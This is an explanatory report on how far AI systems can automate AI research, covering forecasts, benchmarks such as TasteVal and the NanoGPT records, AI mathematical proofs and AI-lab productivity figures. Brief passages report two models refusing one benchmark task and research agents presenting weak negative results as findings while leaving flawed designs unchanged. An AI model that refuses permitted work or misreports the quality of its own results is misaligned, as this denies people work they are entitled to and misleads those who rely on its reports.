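*AI 2027* also expects skill to spread from AI research to other fields. Its guess is that extending this skill to every cognitive task would be a jump about half the size of the one from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, especially if the AI had trained in environments designed to teach general skills. Newman's essay quotes this passage as an example of how much the forecast depends on intuition.

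Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback. In his view, as summarised by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Such a system could still be bad at many jobs. The missing data Reed describes may therefore make a sealed laboratory's AI less useful without making it safe.

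### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a more general doubt about how far automated research would go. When Patel asked him in the November debate with Kokotajlo why extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon, Erdil said the two debaters differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity".

Erdil defines an explosion as self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data, apart from data that AI generates. The gains must continue through many factors of ten before they taper off, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the existing evidence does not justify much confidence that they would, so he puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 much lower than Kokotajlo does. His doubt does not depend on AI being bad at research, so it is compatible with rapid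 automation of AI R&D.

Kokotajlo replied that progress would probably accelerate a lot once AI did all the research. He expects the limitations of current AI, including its need for so much data, to "melt away relatively quickly" as progress speeds up. An AI that learned from a few examples would need far fewer training tasks, which would remove most of the difficulty with other fields. But his prediction depends on automated researchers being able to make AI learn efficiently with the data and computing power they already have, which Erdil doubts.

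Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier, too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he expected that automating everything people can do remotely would take about 30 years. His median date for full automation is now 2040. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He evidently thinks an AI could do both and still be more than a decade away from doing everyone's job.

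## How well AI systems design and interpret experiments

Much of the disagreement so far is about how good AI systems are at deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Forecasters had to estimate this skill from surveys of people because few tests measured it separately from programming. In October 2026, P-Zero Research released *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that measures part of this skill. *TasteVal* gave models and human experts the same research problems and compared how much computing power each needed to make progress. Unpublished results from P-Zero had already influenced Lifland's forecast before the release.

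### How TasteVal separates judgement from coding

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words, and another agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't do well merely by being a better programmer. Experiments run one at a time until they have used 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or until 120 hours have passed. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

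This arrangement works only if the Coder adds no judgement of its own. One AI monitor therefore rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another sends back reports that interpret the results or suggest next steps. The Researcher can see its score on one set of data, but the final grade comes from a hidden set.

P-Zero keeps the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but it published an unused one. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million for training a small language model. All nine languages count equally in the score, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, so the Researcher could repeat the Zulu text four or five times or give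 Zulu a smaller share. It could also ignore the imbalance and spend its time filtering out spam and cookie notices.

P-Zero recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read about their field for 4 to 16 hours, then worked with the same Coder and the same budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the baseline may be lower than what a researcher with today's usual tools would achieve.

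A Researcher that cannot see the code might miss something important. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it performed about as well as when it directed a separate Coder.

### A compute multiplier worked by hand

TasteVal's main measure is the **compute multiplier**, the computing time the expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs. Since a model and an expert rarely finish with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the worse of their two final scores.

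Suppose a naive solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution, after 40 hours, scores 1. A model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The expert's final score is lower, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach 1. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

On another task, the same model finishes at only 0.6, a score the expert passed after 5 hours, so its multiplier is 5/40, or 0.125. TasteVal combines tasks with the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 2 × 0.125, or 0.5. An ordinary average would be about 1.06 and would make the model look as good as the expert, even though it was twice as efficient on one task and one-eighth as efficient on the other.

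Jaffe and Sherburn compare models far from the expert's level with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result to the expert scale. A multiplier of 2 always means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip. A company with half as many chips running side by side would not necessarily get that result, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from earlier experiments.

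### Models against experts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts at each task. These are some of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
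| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard set-up whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one task, but leaving it out for every model barely changed their results.

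Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend. Since the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14.0 months (6.6 to 54). The change of pace does not depend entirely on the two newest models. When Jaffe and Sherburn left them out and repeatedly resampled the data, a significant break still appeared 82% of the time.

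The models were also much cheaper. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5, including chip time, and $9,123 for an expert, about 32 times as much. Most of the expert cost was salary, at $119 an hour.

### Why final scores show no acceleration

Progress looks less dramatic in the last column of the table. Final scores relative to the expert have doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period, with no statistically significant break in December 2025.

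The two measures can be reconciled because each doubling of the multiplier went with roughly the same gain in score, about 0.15. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled a little over three times and the final score rose by 0.48. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier doubled about three more times and the score rose by 0.44. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern. When each extra gain in score takes more computing than the last, a small lead in score can correspond to a large saving in time.

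Final scores rose from 0.22 to 0.70 in two and a half years, then from 0.70 to 1.14 in less than ten months, so they began rising faster in absolute terms. But doubling time measures proportional growth, and the second gain was proportionally much smaller. Using only those three models, the doubling time of the final score falls from about 18 months to about 14. With so few models, a change that small is hard to tell from chance.

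Both measures matter for recursive self-improvement. A company that can reach known results with half the computing power can test more ideas. But self-improvement also requires results that people have not reached, and the best model finished only 14% above the best expert. Models seem to be getting better at making progress late in a run. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still raised their scores on the hidden data, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

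### Hiding the score

Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to imitate research that has no ready-made score. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and it had no validation data. After the change, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06.

With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts could see their score and would probably have done worse without it. Still, Newman and Lambert might have expected a loss of about half when checking gets harder.

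The models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. This is some evidence that newer models are better at deciding what to measure, but each task still had a definite score that a careful reader could partly guess.

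### More thinking and better predictions

Judgement improved when the model spent longer thinking. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a version that had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six tasks, the ordinary version needed 1.38 times as much compute as this version (0.86 to 2.18), but this version cost 53% more.

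The interval includes zero improvement, but the transcripts suggest how extra thinking could help. With extra thinking, the model often made numerical predictions before seeing results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature much more widely. A company short of chips for experiments might therefore benefit from having the model think more, although thinking also uses chips.

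A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs, showing each model an experiment's description and the scores of the experiments before it. They divided each prediction's error by how much scores had typically changed between experiments in that run. Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.61, and the average can't fall below about 0.21 because of random variation in training.

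The best models have closed about half of that gap. Their errors have been shrinking by about 0.05 a year, and if the fitted trend continues, the models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Prediction has improved much more steadily than the compute multiplier, so it probably explains little of the multiplier's jump since December 2025.

### Mistaking noise for progress

Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. If two identical runs can differ by 0.02, a 0.01 gain from a new method may be random variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

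The best experts also worked in smaller steps. They proposed about 49 experiments per run, typically with one change in each, and cancelled about five of them partway through. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24, bundled several training runs into each, and cancelled fewer than one per run, usually because of a bug rather than because the idea looked bad. Opus 5.5 cancelled 1.6 per run, and GPT-6 Astra cancelled 0.1. These models still matched or beat the experts on average, so better experimental habits might improve them considerably.

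Errors of interpretation can be more serious when the tools are wrong. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) asked AI agents to measure how well materials conduct and store heat. The agents designed heating experiments and fitted a simulator to the readings. In some tasks, the simulator left out a real effect, such as a glued joint inside the sample. In one example, the fit looked nearly perfect, but the estimated conductivity was 12% too low.

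Each agent had to give ranges that it was 95% sure contained the true values. When the simulator left out a real physical effect, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2's 99%, compared with 62% for Opus 5.5. Astra and Fable 5.2 succeeded mainly by designing experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, for example by heating the sample gently. Even when Opus 5.5 identified the missing effect, almost a quarter of its ranges did not contain the true value.

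At its highest reasoning settings, Opus 5.5 did more than ten times better on the benchmark's scoring rule, but it used many times more reasoning. TasteVal used the highest settings for nearly all its models, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a company running thousands of copies on cheaper settings could get worse judgement than TasteVal implies. The benchmark tests physics rather than AI research, but trusting a good fit is a danger in both.

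### Good results without invention

Claude Fable 5.0 labelled 540 of the models' final submissions in TasteVal by how new their methods were:

- **Tuned** submissions followed a known recipe with different settings.
- **Composed** ones combined published parts that nobody had put together before.
- **Modified** ones changed the structure of at least one part.
- **Invented** ones contained a part with no precedent in the literature.

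None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor was any of about 1,600 more from the best runs. The weakest runs mostly tuned known recipes, while most submissions from runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were composed.

The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were labelled as tuned, 72% as composed and 8% as modified. Clark's "meat and potatoes" research was therefore enough to match or beat strong researchers on these problems. The labels give little evidence about whether a model could invent something if a problem required it. Other studies test this more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend may slow if further gains require deeper ideas.

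### Picking the better of two ideas

Earlier tests measured judgement without letting the model run experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed models pairs of methods from research papers, without the results, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time after being trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers. Without the training, it and other leading models of the time did no better than chance.

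On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on similar pairs. It scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, without that training, scored 61.1%. Direct training therefore seems to work well for this kind of judgement, and AI companies may not yet have tried it. But both tests supply the goal and the two ideas. Most of the ideas also come from published papers, so the tests include few of the failures that researchers abandon early.

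The experts' poor results are a problem for *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which treats experts' preferences as the right answers. Ten AI safety researchers judged research proposals written by a model, and at first they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and only judgements made with strong confidence were kept. It reached 77% on the final 92 pairs of proposals, which were limited to those a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

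Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the best result for a model, but only 48% when it reasoned less. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it. A commenter on LessWrong objected that in *TASTE* the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 did little thinking and could not search the web. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

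*TastyBench*, an early attempt from December 2025, used citations in place of expert opinion. It took 38 papers about training language models with rewards, ranked them by how quickly other papers cited them, and asked models which of two ideas was more promising. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did badly. No people took the test for comparison, and citations may depend on an author's prestige or computing budget as much as on the choice of idea. The list also included only published papers, whose experiments had mostly succeeded.

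### Choosing the problem

TastyBench distinguishes strategic taste, which includes choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which covers designing experiments and analysing results. TasteVal measures only tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had to assume that strategic taste was improving equally fast when they put their trend into the AI Futures Model. Adding the trend moved the model's forecasts of superintelligence earlier.

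*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer to testing the strategic part. Six models read seven recent papers about language processing. For each paper, a model working alone or as a team proposed five cheap experiments, predicted their outcomes and ranked them by how much they were worth pursuing. Separate agents then attempted every experiment. AI auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new.

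The models were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment they had written down first. Their predictions were also not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals. The company that could run only twenty of its two hundred experiments would therefore have plenty of worthwhile proposals but could not rely on the models to pick the best.

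Even in this test, the models had limited choice. Kanke picked the papers, and each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one chip. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. The auditors were also AI models, which may judge value differently from experienced researchers. Most other tests are narrower. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) mostly surveys experiments in which people gave an agent a task and a way to score the answer.

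### What a decisive test would need

A more conclusive test would give models and experts a broad aim, such as making a company's next model cheaper to train, and let them decide which problems to work on. Both would have the same coding agents and computing budget, with no score to guide their work. The experts should be able to use AI as they normally would, because a company deciding whether it still needs people would compare a model working alone with a person using AI.

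The organisers would also have to run a sample of the experiments that each side rejected, as Kanke did. Otherwise they could not tell whether a good result came from a wise choice or whether most choices would have worked. Several experts would need to work on each problem independently, since the best of two or three attempts depends heavily on who takes part.

The findings would then have to hold in larger models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. To check the rest, the organisers could train a much larger model with and without each side's best discoveries and measure how much computing they saved.

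The cost of experts and the length of the trial would be bigger obstacles than computing power. At TasteVal's price of $2.50 per chip-hour, an attempt with a hundred times the original computing would use $10,000 of chip time, about what one expert attempt cost originally. Six months of an expert's time at $119 an hour would cost more than $120,000. Chan and colleagues, who recommend randomised comparisons of people and AI in AI R&D, acknowledge that such trials take much more effort than ordinary benchmarks. If the compute multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would quadruple during a six-month trial, and the results would describe models that companies had already replaced.

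## Whether AI systems have new ideas or recombine known ones

In TasteVal, the best models did as well as the experts, and none of the models or experts invented anything. But forty hours of experiments may not exhaust the known methods. A self-improvement loop would have to keep finding improvements after the easy ones were gone, and it might then need new ideas.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to clearing an apple tree. The apples are possible improvements to an AI system. A robot picks faster and more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

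λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that AI agents can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds improvements per unit of spending. The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only humans can.

Suppose there are 100 improvements, agents can reach 60 of them, and agents search five times as fast as people for the same money. If r_H is 1 per million dollars, the formula gives these totals:

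| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 55 | 39 |
| $1 million | 60 | 63 |
| $2 million | 60 | 86 |

With $2 million, the best plan is to spend about $360,000 on agents and the rest on people, which finds about 90.

In most models of AI research, better AI permanently speeds up progress. In this model, each new AI brings a burst of improvements, then progress returns to its human pace until the next AI arrives. A second copy of the same agent adds little, because the first has already found the improvements that both can reach, so running more copies is a poor substitute for a more capable agent. On a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance well-studied optimisation problems by between a week and a month of professional work before they stalled.

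These bursts of improvements could still sustain a loop, because each one helps to build a more capable system. If each gain in capability leads to another 1.2 times as large, the gains keep growing. If the next gain is only 0.8 times as large, they shrink, and the total gain never exceeds five times the first. The outcome depends on how many improvements are just beyond what the agents can currently find, which nobody has measured.

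Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as anything an agent can find, so a high apple, which an agent can't find, might require only longer experiments rather than originality. However, they cite several benchmarks on which agents found superficial speed-ups and no new algorithms. In one case, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematical library.

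### Agents' designs and human designs

*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents depart from what people have done. Six agents worked on six tasks, such as classifying images and forecasting the weather, both with and without a prepared set of human papers and code. Each of the 72 combinations had up to 24 hours on one chip. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 combinations, but eight of those were on a single task, classifying emotions in text.

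To compare designs, Yang and colleagues split 327 human entries into modules and listed the choices people had made for each one. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. If an agent copied a published method but changed how it combined predictions, the distance between the two methods would be one.

Of the agents' methods, 45.3% had the same design as a human method and another 28.4% differed in one module. Only 3.2% did not fit the human framework at all, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task.

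The remaining 96.8% doesn't prove that agents only recombine known ideas, because the study has no human comparison. Yang and colleagues built the framework from human methods, so all of those methods fit it. A fair comparison would build the framework from older papers and count how many newer ones fell outside it, and most might not. Some agent methods also counted as inside the framework despite containing new parts, because the researchers added an option whenever an agent's choice suited an existing module.

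The study gives better evidence that agents search narrowly. In up to ten successive attempts per combination, they tried a median of only 3.5 different designs. Agents with internet access looked up existing methods for their task in just 2 of 60 combinations, so they were mostly recombining what they remembered.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *AI4AI-Bench* whether agents change how a model learns or only how a training run goes. An agent had four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. The new code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scored the result. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1 is perfect.

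The average was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two-fifths of attempts scored below the original. Of the 263 submissions Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only settings such as the run length or learning rate, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule, the training signal or the data, and averaged 0.226. The share of such changes rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest.

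Stronger systems also made more of these changes, so the changes may not explain the whole difference in scores. The low averages are also hard to interpret. A perfect score on one task is impossible because it would require a language model that predicted every word with certainty, and no human researchers took the test.

An agent can replace the core of a learning algorithm without having a new idea. One project trained a model to solve puzzles by trial and reward. Some agents instead generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves. This change achieved a perfect score and was one of the most successful, but it was also one of the least original, since imitation learning is decades old.

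### The NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) graded each record by how deep its idea was and where the idea came from.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate and found no invention in any of them. One agent did notice that the program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

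Four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. About a third of the records after the first 20 contained an invented idea. If agents invented at that rate, the chance that four records would contain no invented idea would still be about one in five.

Later results on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes, fit the apple-picking model fairly well. In May 2026, agents narrowly beat the human record. A later comparison by Prime Intellect lists a human record of 2,600 steps and a best agent result of 2,726, set by an agent running on Claude Fable 5. People had apparently overtaken the agents again, although AI may have helped them.

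### Open-ended questions

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI and several universities, attempts a whole research project. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe its steps:

1. It proposes hypotheses within a field that a person names, and discards those too close to published work.
2. It writes code and runs experiments, building on the most promising versions.
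3. It writes a paper, searching for relevant work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer scores the paper.

In 2025, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned.

That workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage, so the system did not supply all the judgement. Yamada and colleagues report naive ideas, faulty experiments and inaccurate citations, and say it is unclear whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. *Nature* published the work in 2026, but the models it used are now old.

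A newer experiment suggests that originality may not be the main obstacle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The papers' authors graded the agents' work and firmly rejected both attempts. However, they scored originality 3 out of 4 for one attempt and 2 out of 4 for the other, and no other criterion scored higher on either.

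The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. These are mostly failures of judgement and persistence, though the graders knew that AI had written the papers and there were only two projects.

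### Discoveries in mathematics and cryptography

AI has gone much further in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine called the work innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. An amateur used ChatGPT to solve another old Erdős problem. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related fields.

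In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed none, and one expert called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on 20 November. The hypothesis strictly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

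Nobody can yet say how original the proof is. It is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). In August, Claude proved a weaker result about the same problem, and the mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from those methods to a proof of the hypothesis itself. The November proof therefore either uses different ideas or follows a route that Maynard missed.

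More discoveries followed within two weeks. Radar Digital reported in December that Google DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about objects in number theory called class groups. An internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in November that the attack does not break the current US standards, but the group expects the attack to improve.

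These results show that AI can do more than repeat what it has read. The quasi-Riemann proof also shows that recombining known ideas can solve a problem that experts thought was beyond them.

### From proofs to training runs

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is an example of how much AI's progress in mathematics has changed opinion. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes his remark from April 2025 that models had memorised almost every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he gave a much shorter forecast, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

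Success in mathematics is reasonable evidence that an AI system can find ideas for AI research, but weaker evidence that it can test them. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed while working on its August result, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. It could reject them by reasoning and by having 60 other agents check the work. In AI research, many ideas can only be tested with a training run. At five minutes each, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, 650 runs would take a little over two days on one chip. At the 12 hours that AI4AI-Bench allows, they would take almost 11 months. A successful run is also less conclusive than a proof, because the gain may be noise or may disappear in a larger model.

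Public records up to August 2026 are consistent with this difference. METR looked for areas where the pace of discovery had changed. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL, for example, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. But METR saw no clear change in any of seven optimisation problems, including training small models quickly and improving the chess program Stockfish. Optimisation resembles AI R&D more closely than mathematics or finding vulnerabilities does.

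The cost of experiments can't be the whole explanation, because one of the seven series advances through mathematical proofs. It tracks the best known limit on how fast a computer can multiply very large matrices. METR suggests that people may have spent more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, or that some fields may be harder for models than others. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate makes secrecy more plausible. The August figures predate the autumn's proofs, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

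### Recombination in past AI progress

People often defend AI systems by arguing that human researchers mostly recombine ideas too. The transformer, for example, uses attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, which all came from earlier papers. Its designers' boldest step was to leave out the recurrent network that most language systems then used. Whether that counts as invention depends on how finely one divides the design into parts.

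METR's NanoGPT data allow a rough test:

| Source of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 times | Switching to a faster attention library |
| Adapted with major changes | 3.0 times | Using a pattern from image networks in a language model |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times | The Muon optimiser, a new way to update a model's parameters |

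Because the speed-ups multiply, they should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress and invented ones for about a seventh. An AI that never invented anything could have made most of the progress, at least in this contest.

But other researchers had to invent the imported ideas first. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, because contestants were still catching up with published research. As they caught up, the share of records that were inventions rose to about a third. An AI company at the frontier has fewer outside ideas left to borrow, so its position is closer to that of the later contestants.

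The contest may also understate the value of invention. Muon cut the training time by 21%, and developers then used it in much larger models such as Kimi K2. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites experiments in which the gains from new algorithms grew as models got larger, so a contest on a small model would not capture much of that benefit.

If AI did all the research, it would have to replenish the supply of ideas it recombined. It might not need to do so often, since one invention can make many new combinations possible. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries make it possible for agents to find more, but their equations leave this out.

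Persistence may matter as much as inspiration. METR interviewed two of the most active NanoGPT contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work. Agents can try far more failed ideas than people can, as long as detecting each failure takes little time or compute.

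## What the AI companies' own records show

AI companies keep most of their research private, so public contests and papers are a poor guide to how much AI contributes to it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their own researchers use AI, and Anthropic let METR inspect some of its confidential data. The figures are most detailed for coding because code is easy to count.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

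Tom's Hardware reported earlier in 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its programs. By September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in October. Anthropic's engineers contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, the amount was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

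Kwa converted the eightfold figure into labour uplift. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code implies an uplift of about 2.8. This estimate hardly depends on σ, which measures how well coding can substitute for other work. If σ is low, coding must have become extremely fast to yield that much code, which frees time for other work, whereas a high σ means that researchers have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

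The value of the new code matters more. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divided the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83, which lowered it to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2. Kwa's overall estimate was about 2.5.

The same formula gives a much wider range of answers for the third quarter. A 45-fold increase implies an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if σ is 1 and 12 if σ is 2. Such a large jump within a few months may also mean that much of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's examples of such code include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

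Claude has also become better at handling vague instructions. Its success rate on Anthropic's least-specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% over the six months to May 2026.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes a measure that covers more than code, which is how much of its AI R&D AI does. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) puts the verb in quotation marks in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the word does call for caution. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own role, and people supervised the work it was rated as leading.

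The share could also rise without any change in who makes the important decisions. Suppose easier coding leads a team to start 50 small engineering jobs it would once have skipped, and Claude runs all 50. Claude's share of the work would rise, although people would still choose every major project. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like this one, which would help with the grading problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Nearly all of the rise that Todd extrapolates from happened within six months.

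### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met this goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, which would require research taste as well as implementation.

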